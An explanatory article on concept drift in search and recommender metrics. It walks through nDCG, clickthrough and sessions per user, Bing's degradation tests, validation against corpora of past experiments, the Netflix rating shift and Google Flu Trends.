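# Concept drift in search and recommender metrics: how success measures lose validity, and how to detect it

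## What ranking metrics measure and what it means for them to drift

A ranking system orders a large set of items for one person at one moment. A search engine orders documents in response to a query. A recommender system, such as the feed of a video service, orders items without a query, using records of what the user and other people did before. Companies change these systems constantly and need a number, called a metric, that shows whether a new version serves people better than the old one. Logs don't record whether a searcher found what she needed or whether an evening of videos was worth the time, so metrics count something that tends to accompany success, such as clicks, minutes watched or relevance labels. Concept drift is the machine-learning term for a change over time in the relation between recorded data and what people infer from them. When it affects a metric, the metric's meaning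 changes even though its name and formula stay the same.

### Scoring a ranking

Offline evaluation scores a ranking without live users. An evaluator collects a set of queries, asks human assessors to label how relevant each document is to each query, and computes a score from the labels in the order in which the system returned the documents. One standard score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Järvelin and Kekäläinen presented it in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002) because the large test collections of the time counted a document as relevant if a single sentence in it pertained to the request, so a system that found excellent documents could score no better than one that found marginal ones. They used four grades of relevance, from 0 to 3, and assumed that highly relevant documents are worth more than marginal ones and that a document further down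 the list is worth less because the user is less likely to reach it.

In the form now in common use, with rel(i) for the label of the document at rank i:

DCG = sum over ranks i of rel(i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible ordering)

Suppose a search returns three documents with labels 2, 0 and 3, and no other relevant document exists. The divisors for the three ranks are 1, 1.58 and 2, so the DCG is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The best ordering, 3 then 2 then 0, has a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26. The list therefore scores 3.5 / 4.26, or 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The evaluator averages such scores over many queries and compares the averages of different systems.

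Parts of this formula are assumptions about how users behave. Järvelin and Kekäläinen chose a logarithm because dividing by the rank itself would discount late documents too steeply for a user willing to read on, and they let the evaluator change the base to represent more or less patient readers. Their own discount starts at the rank equal to the base, so with base 2 the first two documents keep their full value and the same three-item list scores 0.78. A variant common in industry replaces each label with 2 to the power of the label, minus 1, and gives the list a score of 0.73.

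Online evaluation counts what live users do. Clickthrough rate is the share of searches, or of displayed items, that receive a click. Dwell time is how long a user stays on a page after clicking, watch time is the minutes of video played, and return visits are the sessions a user begins in the following days or weeks. Practitioners call many of these quantities engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), several of whose authors work on large commercial recommenders, says the core of most such systems is ranking items by the probability of a wanted reaction, such as sharing or a long dwell. It adds that this may or may not produce value for the people concerned, which is one reason operators mix in other signals.

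### Targets, proxies and validity

A metric's target is what it is meant to represent, such as user satisfaction or long-term value to the user. A proxy metric replaces a target that is too slow, expensive or elusive to observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this way of thinking from the social sciences into the study of computer systems. In one of its examples, researchers cannot observe socioeconomic status, so they often infer it from income. This inference assumes that income reflects status and that the records reflect a person's income. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. The paper recounts a fault that Human Rights Watch reported in Britain's Universal Credit benefit. The system totalled wages over a rolling month, so a claimant with paydays on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn double the true monthly wage. A search engine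 that logs some clicks twice has the same kind of fault. Drift concerns the first assumption, which in this case is that clicks reflect satisfaction.

A metric is valid to the degree that it supports the conclusions people draw from it about the target. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, restates Jacobs and Wallach's view that validity comes in degrees and depends on context. Drift is possible because of this dependence on context. An operator who shows that clicks indicate satisfaction has shown it only for a particular page design, set of users and collection of documents.

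The link between behaviour and target can be expressed as a probability. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. People may reply to a post because it angers them, click to find out what it is about, or watch out of temptation. The researchers therefore treated each action as evidence about an unobserved variable V, which equals 1 when the user values the post. They wanted to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the post given everything the user did. To do so, they had to assume what one action meant, and they chose to assume that a user who presses the "See less often" button does not value the post. Applied to millions of users, the model ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click.

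Their estimate also depends on comparing posts shown at random with posts that the algorithm chose, and it assumes that people who value a post behave the same way in both settings. Milli and colleagues call the method heuristic and say it can fail if the company has long tuned its algorithm for clicks, because users may then click more on the algorithm's choices for reasons unrelated to value. The method therefore assumes that a click means the same thing when the ranking algorithm changes, and drift occurs when that assumption fails.

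### Concept drift and population shift

In supervised learning, a model predicts a quantity y from inputs x. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) define concept drift broadly as any change in the joint distribution of x and y between two points in time. They reserve "real" concept drift for a change in P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Their example is a reader of property news who is looking for a flat, so articles about dwellings are relevant to her and articles about holiday homes are not. Once she has bought a flat and begun to plan a holiday, the reverse is true, even though the stream of articles has not changed. If the news site instead appoints an editor with a different style while the reader's interests stay the same, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes but P(y|x) does not.

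The second situation has several names, including covariate shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) reports published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other. The plain term for the counterpart in ranking is population shift, which means a change in the mix of users, queries or items while the relation between metric and target stays the same.

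For a ranking metric, x is what the system logs about a search or a visit, and y is the target. Metric drift is a change in the relation between them, so that the same metric value implies a different level of the target. Gama and colleagues compare sudden drift to replacing a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental drift to a sensor that slowly wears out. A redesigned results page resembles the new sensor, and a gradual change in users' habits resembles the wear. They also stress that real drift, a change in P(y|x), can happen without any change in the inputs. A click dashboard shows only x, so it can stay level for a year while P(y|x) changes. Methods that handle real drift, including many statistical drift detectors, typically need some feedback about y.

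### A thousand searches

An invented example shows how clickthrough rate can drift as a measure of satisfaction. Of 1,000 searches, 600 get a click. Users are satisfied in 90% of the searches with a click and 20% of those without, which makes 540 + 80 = 620 satisfied searches, or 62%. The search engine then starts showing short answers at the top of the results page. Now only 400 of 1,000 searches get a click, and 90% of those still satisfy the user. But many people read the answer and leave satisfied without clicking, which is called good abandonment, so 60% of the searches without a click are also satisfied. That makes 360 + 360 = 720 satisfied searches. Clickthrough has fallen from 60% to 40%, while satisfaction has risen from 62% to 72%.

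The last column below shows a pure population shift. Harder queries become more common and clicks fall by the same amount, but satisfaction rates do not change.

| | Before | Answers on the page | Population shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Satisfied, among clicked | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Satisfied, among unclicked | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Clickthrough rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
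| Satisfied overall | 62% | 72% | 48% |

In the population shift, satisfaction drops to 48%, so the fall in clickthrough is a correct warning. Under the old rates, a clickthrough rate of c implies that a share 0.2 + 0.7c of searches are satisfied, which fits both the first and last columns. With answers on the page, the share becomes 0.6 + 0.3c, so a clickthrough rate of 60%, which used to imply 62% satisfied, would now imply 78%. This change in the relationship between clickthrough and satisfaction is metric drift in the strict sense. Satisfaction rises by 10 points overall because the loss of clicks would have lowered it by 14 points at the old rates, but the higher satisfaction of unclicked searches added 24.

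The click log is identical in the second and third columns, so an analyst who has only the log cannot tell a success from a failure, however many searches it contains. Asking a random sample of about fifty users whose searches ended without a click would be enough to distinguish 20% from 60%, if those who answer are typical.

In this example, P(x) and P(y|x) both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention that combination only for completeness, because they consider it rare and impossible to solve. They study classifiers that learned from old data and must work on new data. Search engine operators have an easier task, since they can collect new answers about satisfaction. The claim of rarity is also doubtful for metrics, because a redesign that changes what a click means will usually change the number of clicks too.

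### Three levels of validity

Whether a metric is valid depends on the conclusion drawn from it. An analyst may want to know whether a particular search succeeded, which of several systems tested under the same conditions serves people best, or whether a planned change will help and by how much. Good evidence that a metric is valid for one of these questions does not show that it is valid for the others.

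After the redesign in the example, a click is as good a sign of success as before, since nine in ten searches with a click still satisfy the user, but the meaning of a missing click has changed. An A/B test, which assigns users at random to the page with or without answers, would show clickthrough 20 points lower on the page with answers, even though that page satisfies more people. A team that launches only changes that raise clickthrough would therefore reject the redesign.

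A signal too weak to judge one search can still be good enough to compare two systems. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each measurement contains error, but if the errors don't favor either direction, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Clicks that only weakly reflect satisfaction can likewise show which of two search engines is better over a million searches, as long as the errors are alike for both. Self-reported heights on dating sites break this condition because both sexes exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would therefore give a precise but wrong figure for the difference between men and women. Similarly, if one ranking attracts clicks out of mere curiosity, the comparison is biased in its favor, and more data will not remove the bias.

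Comparisons between systems can stay valid when absolute ratings drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people read answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. It used only pairs of models whose versions never changed, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters became harder to satisfy but kept the same order of preference. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

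A change in who votes does not explain this, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, which the study used as a proxy for a voter. Harder prompts are more difficult to rule out, because the log contains no prompt text. Chen and colleagues could control for language, length and a set of difficulty tags, and the rise remained. Across the whole platform, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start. Using that share to measure model quality would therefore have missed the improvement.

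Experiments provide the relevant evidence about the effect of a change. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method that scores a proxy metric by comparing its response to a series of A/B tests with that of a long-run outcome. One trial simulated 30 experiments using logs from a short-video platform, with 7,176 users and about 1.4 million interactions. It compared early watch time, early session starts and early clickthrough with later watch time and retention. The method considers both how strongly the short-run and long-run effects correlate and how often they point the same way, whereas standard practice, according to the paper, is to rank proxies by correlation alone. Correlation alone can miss harm. If the long-run effect of every change were exactly one point lower than its short-run effect, the correlation would be perfect, but a change with a short-run gain of half a point would still cause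 a long-run loss. Because the long-run outcome in that trial is partly watch time, agreement would show that early viewing forecasts later viewing, but not whether either is good for the viewer.

What a single interaction indicates about satisfaction can change while the overall metric stays valid. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate problems in which x causes y from those in which y causes x, as a disease causes its symptoms. A click comes before the satisfaction it leads to, but satisfaction usually comes before a "like". For example, if 20% of satisfied viewers and 2% of dissatisfied viewers press the "like" button, and half of all viewers are satisfied, then 11% of viewers press it and 91% of the presses come from satisfied viewers. If the satisfied share falls to 20%, only 5.6% of viewers press it and 71% of the presses come from satisfied viewers. The probability that a viewer who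 pressed "like" was satisfied, P(y|x), has fallen, even though satisfied and dissatisfied viewers each press the button at the same rate as before. The same formula still converts the overall rate of likes into the share of satisfied viewers.

### Less accurate models and metrics that were never valid

A ranking system can get worse while its metric remains valid. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) describes the plan for a shared evaluation exercise in which participants' search systems are run on test sets from successively later dates. The organisers compute nDCG on each set and the relative drop between sets. A large drop indicates that a system handles newer queries and documents poorly. If the labels are current, nDCG is working as intended, and the engineers should update the system.

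The two problems often share a cause. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) attributes drift in recommendation to a mix of user behaviour, system changes such as a new interface, and outside events, and notes that people seldom know whether or when such changes have occurred. In the example, showing answers on the results page would cause both problems. A model that predicts clicks would start to predict too many, and clickthrough would stop tracking satisfaction as it did before. Retraining the model on recent clicks would correct its predictions, but managers would still misread what clickthrough means.

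Other metrics were poor from the start. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but being arrested was not the same as committing a crime even when the tool came into use. Similarly, a click on a lurid headline may never have been good evidence that the reader valued the article. Diagnosing drift requires measuring the relation between metric and target at two dates and finding that it was stronger, or at least different, at the earlier one. With only a present-day measurement, a weak relation could equally reflect decay or a bad original choice. The distinction affects the repair, since a drifted metric may need only a new conversion from clicks to satisfaction, while one that never tracked its target needs replacing.

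### Moving targets

So far y has kept its meaning while its relation to x changed, but its meaning may change too. In *Measuring algorithmically infused societies*, a perspective article in *Nature*, Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) argue that where algorithms shape what people read and buy and whom they meet, the things researchers try to measure are "moving targets", because both the meaning of a concept and the way of measuring it can change over time. They write that a measurement may become invalid because it fails to adapt to such changes or because it affects the outcome it measures.

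Wagner and colleagues use popularity rankings as an example of a measure that affects what it measures. When a music service lists songs by number of plays, more people play the songs at the top, so next week's count reflects the songs' position on the list as well as listeners' taste. This can happen without cheating, but once money depends on the count, people have a reason to try to raise the count itself, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Wagner and colleagues treat a prediction's influence on its own outcome as a special case of concept drift. They argue that this can happen but don't estimate how often ranking metrics fail in this way or how badly.

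Its idea of a moving target does, however, show that the Chatbot Arena votes can be interpreted in two ways. If the target is the quality of a fixed set of answers, the share of "both are bad" votes drifted, because the models had not changed. If the target is how satisfied people are with those answers, the votes correctly recorded a real fall in satisfaction. Collecting more data would not settle which interpretation is right, since they differ only in what the metric is supposed to measure. Wagner and colleagues suggest borrowing adaptive methods from machine learning, which update a model while it is in use. Such methods could re-estimate the link between clicks and satisfaction every week, but only if the operator has decided what counts as satisfaction and keeps asking users about it.

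## Testing a metric before relying on it

Drift can be detected only by comparison with an earlier measurement, so a team needs evidence of what a metric means, beyond a plausible story, before it bases decisions on it. In one A/B test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and the faulty version seemed to advance both. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that Bing should have made its results worse on purpose if these short-term gains had really served its long-term goals.

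People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money at first, but later loses its customers.

### Why Bing chose sessions per user

To find a better metric, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

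A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each start 10 sessions a month, with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If bad results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises by 10% to 22,000. If those users then start only 9 sessions each, the total falls to 19,800, which is lower than the original total even though each session still has more queries than before.

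The number of users cannot show which version is better in an A/B test, because the experimenter decides how many people see each one. Queries per session is ambiguous. It rises when people have to rephrase their searches, but it can fall either because they found the answer at once or because they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues would minimise it only if users still complete their tasks. They wanted to increase the remaining metric, sessions per user, because they reasoned that satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its overall evaluation criterion, the measure that decides whether a change launches. The assumption that a better experience also attracts more users, which an A/B test cannot measure, remained untested.

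### Making search worse on purpose

One way to test a metric is to degrade the product deliberately and see how the metric changes. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes such an experiment on a large commercial search engine in the United States. For 47 days in early 2011, half of 2.2 million users received results from an older, simpler ranking model that scored about 3 points lower on nDCG. At least one of the top ten results differed for almost every query, though the top three stayed the same for many.

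Queries per session were already higher on the first day, at 3.66 for the degraded version against 3.57 for the normal one. The paper rescales its absolute figures, so only the comparison matters. Sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, and the loss took almost two weeks to reach statistical significance. An analyst who checked on the third day and treated more queries and more sessions as improvements would have launched the worse ranking.

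The three-day rise may be partly chance. Song and colleagues call it significant in their conclusion, but when discussing the daily statistics they report that sessions per user reached significance only after almost two weeks. Kohavi and colleagues explain why early trends can mislead. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% bounds that apply after three weeks. As more data arrive, the running average drifts back towards zero, and a team hoping for an effect can mistake this for a real trend. Kohavi and colleagues could not find any Bing experiment in which novelty, or users' slow adjustment to a change, turned a significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. The delay in sessions per user is therefore better established than the reversal.

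Most of the harm was also hidden in averages over all users, because many people never saw a badly ranked page. Song and colleagues selected about 450 queries for which human assessors judged the degraded top three results much worse, and followed about 5,000 users in each group who first issued one of these queries after the third week. Among those who saw the degraded results, daily sessions soon fell about 5% below the control group, and 20% below at the lowest point. Queries per user rose for about a week, then fell below the control level.

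Users given the degraded ranking also had a lower clickthrough rate in the first week, but it then climbed back to roughly the control group's level, although the ranking had not improved. These users had begun to bring the search engine easier tasks. Navigational queries, such as the name of a site the user already wants, grew from about 40% of their searches to as much as 64%. The degraded ranking had caused a population shift in the queries, and this shift made clickthrough look healthy again. A team that first checked clickthrough a month after the change would have missed the damage.

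A metric therefore needs a stated reading time as well as a direction. Longer tests do not automatically solve the problem. The width of a 95% confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users)

The confidence interval for clickthrough rate narrows as a test runs and more users arrive. But Kohavi and colleagues found that the interval for sessions per user stayed about as wide over 31 days, because the standard deviation grew faster than the mean and cancelled the gain from extra users. Teams that want more precision on sessions per user need more users per day. Running the test longer helps only if the effect grows, as it seems to have done when users in Song's study gradually lost trust.

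An experiment can also keep affecting users after it ends. After one 47-day experiment at Bing, the difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. After a bug that gave people a very bad experience, the groups had not fully recovered in three months. If the next experiment reuses the same groups, they will already differ when it starts. An A/A test, which gives both groups the same version, can reveal this before the comparison begins.

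### Scoring a metric on past experiments

A single degradation experiment tests a metric against one kind of change, but a company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can check how a candidate metric would have performed in all of them. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a tutorial, names two qualities to look for. Directionality means the metric rises when a change helps users and falls when it hurts them, and sensitivity means it moves detectably when there is a real effect.

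*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing used past experiments to test metrics. Analysts assembled a corpus of experiments, then removed those too small to detect anything and those that were broken, such as tests whose groups had the wrong sizes or whose revenue had implausibly doubled. They then labelled each experiment in a hand-picked corpus as positive or negative for users. Launch decisions were poor labels because teams ran some tests only to learn, held back good ideas for a later version, and launched infrastructure changes that users never noticed. Instead, a panel reviewed each case with the experiment's owner, using user studies and feedback as well as metrics. Labels based only on existing metrics would have favoured those metrics over new ones.

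The analysts then computed the candidate metric for every experiment. One score for sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric moved significantly. For direction, Bing mostly used a score called label agreement:

label agreement = max(matches, mismatches) / number of experiments

A match is an experiment in which the metric moved significantly up and the label is positive, or significantly down and the label is negative. The maximum allows for metrics where lower is better, such as loading time. In an invented corpus of 100 experiments, a click metric moves significantly in 40 and matches the label in 36. Sessions per user moves significantly in only 8 but matches the label in all of them. It still scores only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the click metric.

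Similarly, of the common metrics compared at Bing, sessions per user agreed least with the labels. Dmitriev and Wu attribute this to insensitivity. If people's need for web search is roughly constant, sessions per user rises only when Bing wins searches from a competitor, and few changes do that within a short test. Among the simple metrics, click rates agreed most with the labels, especially click rates on web results, and Bing's undisclosed measures of search success agreed even more. Queries per user, queries per session and ad clicks all agreed better with the labels when a decrease was counted as an improvement, as the ranking bug would suggest.

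The score's weakness is that it ignores mismatches, so a metric with 36 matches and 20 mismatches still gets 0.36. Dmitriev and Wu also define a version that subtracts a penalty for mismatches, but they preferred the simple one because mismatches usually had known causes and could be detected with other metrics. That is reasonable for a company that watches hundreds of metrics, but a small team with only one or two should count the mismatches.

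The method can settle which definition of a metric to use when intuition can't. Time to click measures how long a user takes to click a first result, while time to long click counts only clicks after which the user stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Counting only long clicks nearly doubled sensitivity and tripled label agreement, without adding mismatches. In two experiments the metrics moved significantly in opposite directions, and time to long click moved in the correct direction both times. Changing the dwell-time threshold in five other metrics from 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made little difference across more than 100 experiments.

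If experiments rarely improve a metric, a statistically significant improvement is more likely to be a false alarm. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that few Bing experiments significantly improved sessions per user. In the paper's example, if one idea in 500 works, and a test detects 80% of real effects and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, then 500 tests yield on average 0.8 real detections and about 25 false ones, so only 3% of the significant results are real. If one idea in three works, the figure is 89%. The paper therefore advises teams to repeat tests whose results are barely significant.

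ShareChat, an Indian company with two short-video apps, built a similar corpus. In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) sorted 153 pairs of versions into known outcomes, inconclusive outcomes and A/A tests. They confirmed the known outcomes by repeating the test, watching a long holdout or degrading the product on purpose. The A/A tests show how often a metric raises a false alarm, and the other two sets show how often it misses a real change. Known outcomes also reveal sign errors, in which a metric significantly favours the worse version. A metric's average sensitivity can hide these errors. For example, if the new version was better in two experiments, a metric with test statistics of 9 and −2.5 has a higher average (3.25) than one that scores 2.5 in both, even though its second result significantly favours the worse version.

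*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of corpus and found that daily active users, time spent and a count of days with a positive engagement never contradicted the North Star, a company's chosen long-term measure of success, which is typically growth, retention or revenue. This is good evidence that the three metrics predict the North Star, but not that they predict value to users, which Bing's panel tried to judge. A metric may also have no recorded errors because it has been tested in few experiments. If it has made no sign errors in 60 independent experiments, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

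### How much a corpus can prove, and for how long

A large set of past experiments may contain less information than its size suggests. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examined 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxy metrics at Zalando, an online retailer. Sampling error accounted for about 90% of the variation in the North Star's measured effects, and a few experiments had so much influence on the comparison that the typical candidate was effectively tested on about ten. Measuring the proxy and the North Star on the same customers can also exaggerate their agreement. If the group that gets a new version happens to contain keener customers, both metrics rise even if the version does nothing. Provenzano avoided this by using one random half of the customers to make the decision and the other half to measure its benefit. Using the same customers for both raised the apparent benefit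 of choosing proxies by simple correlation from 0.249 to 0.562.

A team may still be able to use a proxy metric when the evidence for it is weak. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way to combine the proxy with the North Star metric, where the proxy's weight depends on how closely its true effects have followed the North Star's in past experiments. Surrogate indices and long holdouts serve the same purpose, but they need longer records than most teams have when they adopt a metric.

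A corpus of past experiments can also go out of date, because its scores depend on the kinds of change it contains. Loading time reacts strongly when designers add pictures to a page and hardly at all when engineers alter the ranking, so Dmitriev and Wu insist on measuring sensitivity with experiments like those the company runs. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) likewise notes that search-quality metrics are more sensitive in search experiments than in experiments on notifications or home feeds. If a company moves from reordering links to writing answers on the results page, a corpus of old ranking tests will still give clickthrough a high score, even though good abandonment has made that score outdated. The Bing results above come from the early and middle 2010s and mostly concern pages of links. They are a good guide to method, but they are not evidence that click rates would score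 highest today.

This kind of ageing follows from how the scores work, and a team can check for it before it causes a bad launch. The team can date every experiment and compare how well a metric agrees with the labels in older and newer ones. It can also look for cases where its current metrics fail. Bing's hand-picked corpus, for example, included cases of good abandonment, which lowered the measured success rate. Because such a corpus is not representative, Bing's analysts also tried promising metrics on a random sample of recent experiments. These experiments had no labels, but the analysts could still use them to check whether the metrics remained sensitive.

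### What a metric costs and what it rewards

Whether a metric is practical for an organisation depends on more than its direction and sensitivity. In *What Matters in a Measure?*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience at Microsoft to add cost, ease of interpretation, legal and social limits, and effects on the organisation itself. For instance, privacy rules usually prevent human assessors from reading the results of an email search, so engineers have to rely on user behaviour or artificial test data.

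Some of these qualities conflict. For a time, Bing measured search quality on a fresh set of queries every day, which helped it notice news and sports events. But the score varied so much from day to day that it became largely useless for reporting, so Bing began replacing the queries less often. Keeping the same queries makes a score steadier, but they become less representative of what people currently search for. Ease of interpretation matters most when a metric changes unexpectedly. Daily user ratings of one web-based communication tool held steady for 200 days and then began a sustained decline. Because the team had recorded software versions and other details with each rating, it could quickly test whether a new feature, different usage or a logging fault was responsible.

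Thomas and colleagues also ask what people will do once their success depends on the metric. A team that must raise clicks may promote clickbait, and one that must raise time on page may favour pages that are hard to read. Rewarding the average usefulness of results encourages a team to show only the safest ones, while rewarding total usefulness encourages it to add any result with a slight chance of being relevant. Before adopting a metric, a team can look for such problems by asking how it could most easily raise the number without helping anyone.

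Even a metric used in good faith can become hard to overrule. Around 2010 Bing judged search quality by nDCG with labels from paid assessors, and commitment to the score reached board level. For the query "mahjong", the assessors followed Bing's guidelines, which valued broad and reliable sources, and preferred the Wikipedia article to a site where people could play the game. Searchers overwhelmingly clicked the game. Engineers could find such cases fairly easily, but according to Thomas and colleagues it was hard to get everyone to accept a loss on nDCG and look at other metrics as well. Song's experiment had shown that a 3-point fall in nDCG across all queries did harm users, so the score could be valid for a large change to the whole ranking even if it was misleading for a particular query.

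Thomas and colleagues also observed that when a search engine improves, people try harder queries and its offline scores fall. A falling score can therefore accompany growing confidence in the product. Song's users, by contrast, turned to easier queries.

### What to write down at adoption

Bing checks each new offline metric against a corpus of changes with well-understood outcomes and a set of highly reliable labels from real searchers, and also uses a list of questions about cost, stability and incentives. Later work on drift depends on a record of the target, the assumptions that connect the metric to it, the evidence, and the conditions that would make that evidence no longer apply. An entry for sessions per user might look like this, with the last row inferred from the others.

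| Entry | Sessions per user in web search |
|---|---|
| Target | Long-term value to searchers |
| Assumptions | Satisfied people return more often; their need for search is roughly constant; they can switch to a competitor |
| Evidence | Song and colleagues' 2011 degradation test: a loss became significant after almost two weeks. Dmitriev and Wu's corpus: low label agreement, because the metric seldom moves |
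| Conditions that void it | A new definition of a session; reminders that bring people back without a need; a feature that completes in one session what used to take several; users who cannot easily switch |

Some of the conditions that make a metric invalid can be worked out from its formula. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on the MSN home page that moved a block of links higher up. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its clickthrough rate per user fell by 40% because users saw it 200% more often. The rate is a fair measure of a block's quality only while the number of times users see it stays the same. The paper also reports a Bing ranking test in which sessions per user rose both among people who saw extra links under a result and among people who did not, but not overall. The new ranking had moved some users from the first group to the second.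 They were less active than the average user in the first group and more active than the average user in the second, so both averages rose. Comparisons within a group are therefore invalid whenever the change being tested affects who belongs to it.

A condition is useful only if someone can check it. "User behaviour changes" is too vague, but "more than a tenth of searches show an answer on the page" can trigger a review. The record should also contain the baseline numbers, which in the earlier example of a thousand searches would be the satisfaction rates with and without a click. If it also includes the date and the survey question, a later team could ask the same question again and see which rate had changed.

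## Checking whether the counting has changed

Before a team surveys users again, it should check whether the metric still counts the same thing. Someone may have changed the definition of a view, a logging fault may have lost or duplicated events, or the log may have started to include bots. These changes aren't drift in the strict sense, but they look the same on a dashboard and are usually easier to rule out. If nobody recorded the change when it happened, even a very large dataset may not reveal it afterwards.

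### The Netflix ratings of 2004

Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings for a public competition. About 480,000 customers had rated 17,770 films from one to five stars between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren (2010) points out in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* that the mean rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004.

Koren considered three explanations. First, most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and these newcomers may have been easier to please. Second, Netflix may have become better at matching people with films, through better recommendation software or an interface that made customers more aware of films they would like. Recommendations drove about 60% of rentals, so such an improvement could have moved the average. Third, Netflix may have reworded the rating scale. If the meaning of five stars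 changed from "superb movie" to "loved it", customers would give five stars more freely. Koren offered this as a hypothesis and had no record of the change.

Customers who had already been rating films before 2003 also gave higher ratings from early 2004, which ruled out the newcomers. To separate the other two explanations, Koren used a model that splits each rating into two parts:

rating = baseline + match

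The baseline combines the overall average, how generous the customer is at that date and how well liked the film is at that date. The match is how well the film suits the customer. From early 2004 the match rose steadily, as it would if recommendations had improved. The baseline jumped once at the same time, which fits a change of scale. Koren concluded that both changes had probably happened, but could not say what caused the jump. The baseline would also rise if a new page layout led people to rate films that nearly everyone likes, so the jump does not prove that the scale changed. A dated list of changes to the site could have settled the question.

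The 2004 jump may also have distorted another trend. Older films received higher ratings, and the more likely explanation is that people choose them more carefully, not that the films are better. Part of the rise was in the baseline, which would suggest better films, but the baseline rose only for films between 1,000 and 1,500 days old, and Koren suspected that this was a side effect of the jump. Among the about 44 million ratings of films at least 1,500 days old, the baseline stayed flat while the match kept rising.

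### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, was a metric that used search queries to estimate the share of doctor visits involving flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Google aimed to produce each estimate a week or two before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure. Outsiders could then measure the errors by comparing the estimates with the CDC figures.

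Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a team from Google and the CDC, describe how it worked. Google counted weekly searches for 50 million common queries, selected about 40 whose volume had followed the official figures since 2003, and fitted a straight line on a log-odds scale:

log(V / (1 − V)) = a + b × log(Q / (1 − Q))

V is the share of visits that involve flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use the selected queries. The estimate is valid only while a and b stay the same. Selecting the queries was also risky, because some of the 50 million candidate queries will match about 1,150 official data points by chance. The engineers had to remove queries about high-school basketball, which also peak in winter.

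The first failure came with the swine flu pandemic of 2009. During the first wave, from March to August, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.29 with the official figures, compared with 0.91 in earlier years. Over the whole pandemic, the estimates were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points of doctor visits. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up nearly half the model's search volume, and people searched for them less than expected from the number of doctor visits. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer. They add that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which would have changed the official figures too.

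In September 2009 Google refitted the model with about 160 queries, most of them about symptoms. The new version had a correlation of 0.95 in the first wave, which Google had used to fit it, and 0.99 in the second. The second result is better evidence because most of those weeks came after the fitting data.

The second failure was in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Around the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the CDC's figures. The estimated peak also came three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search that winter, but it does not explain two years of overestimates.

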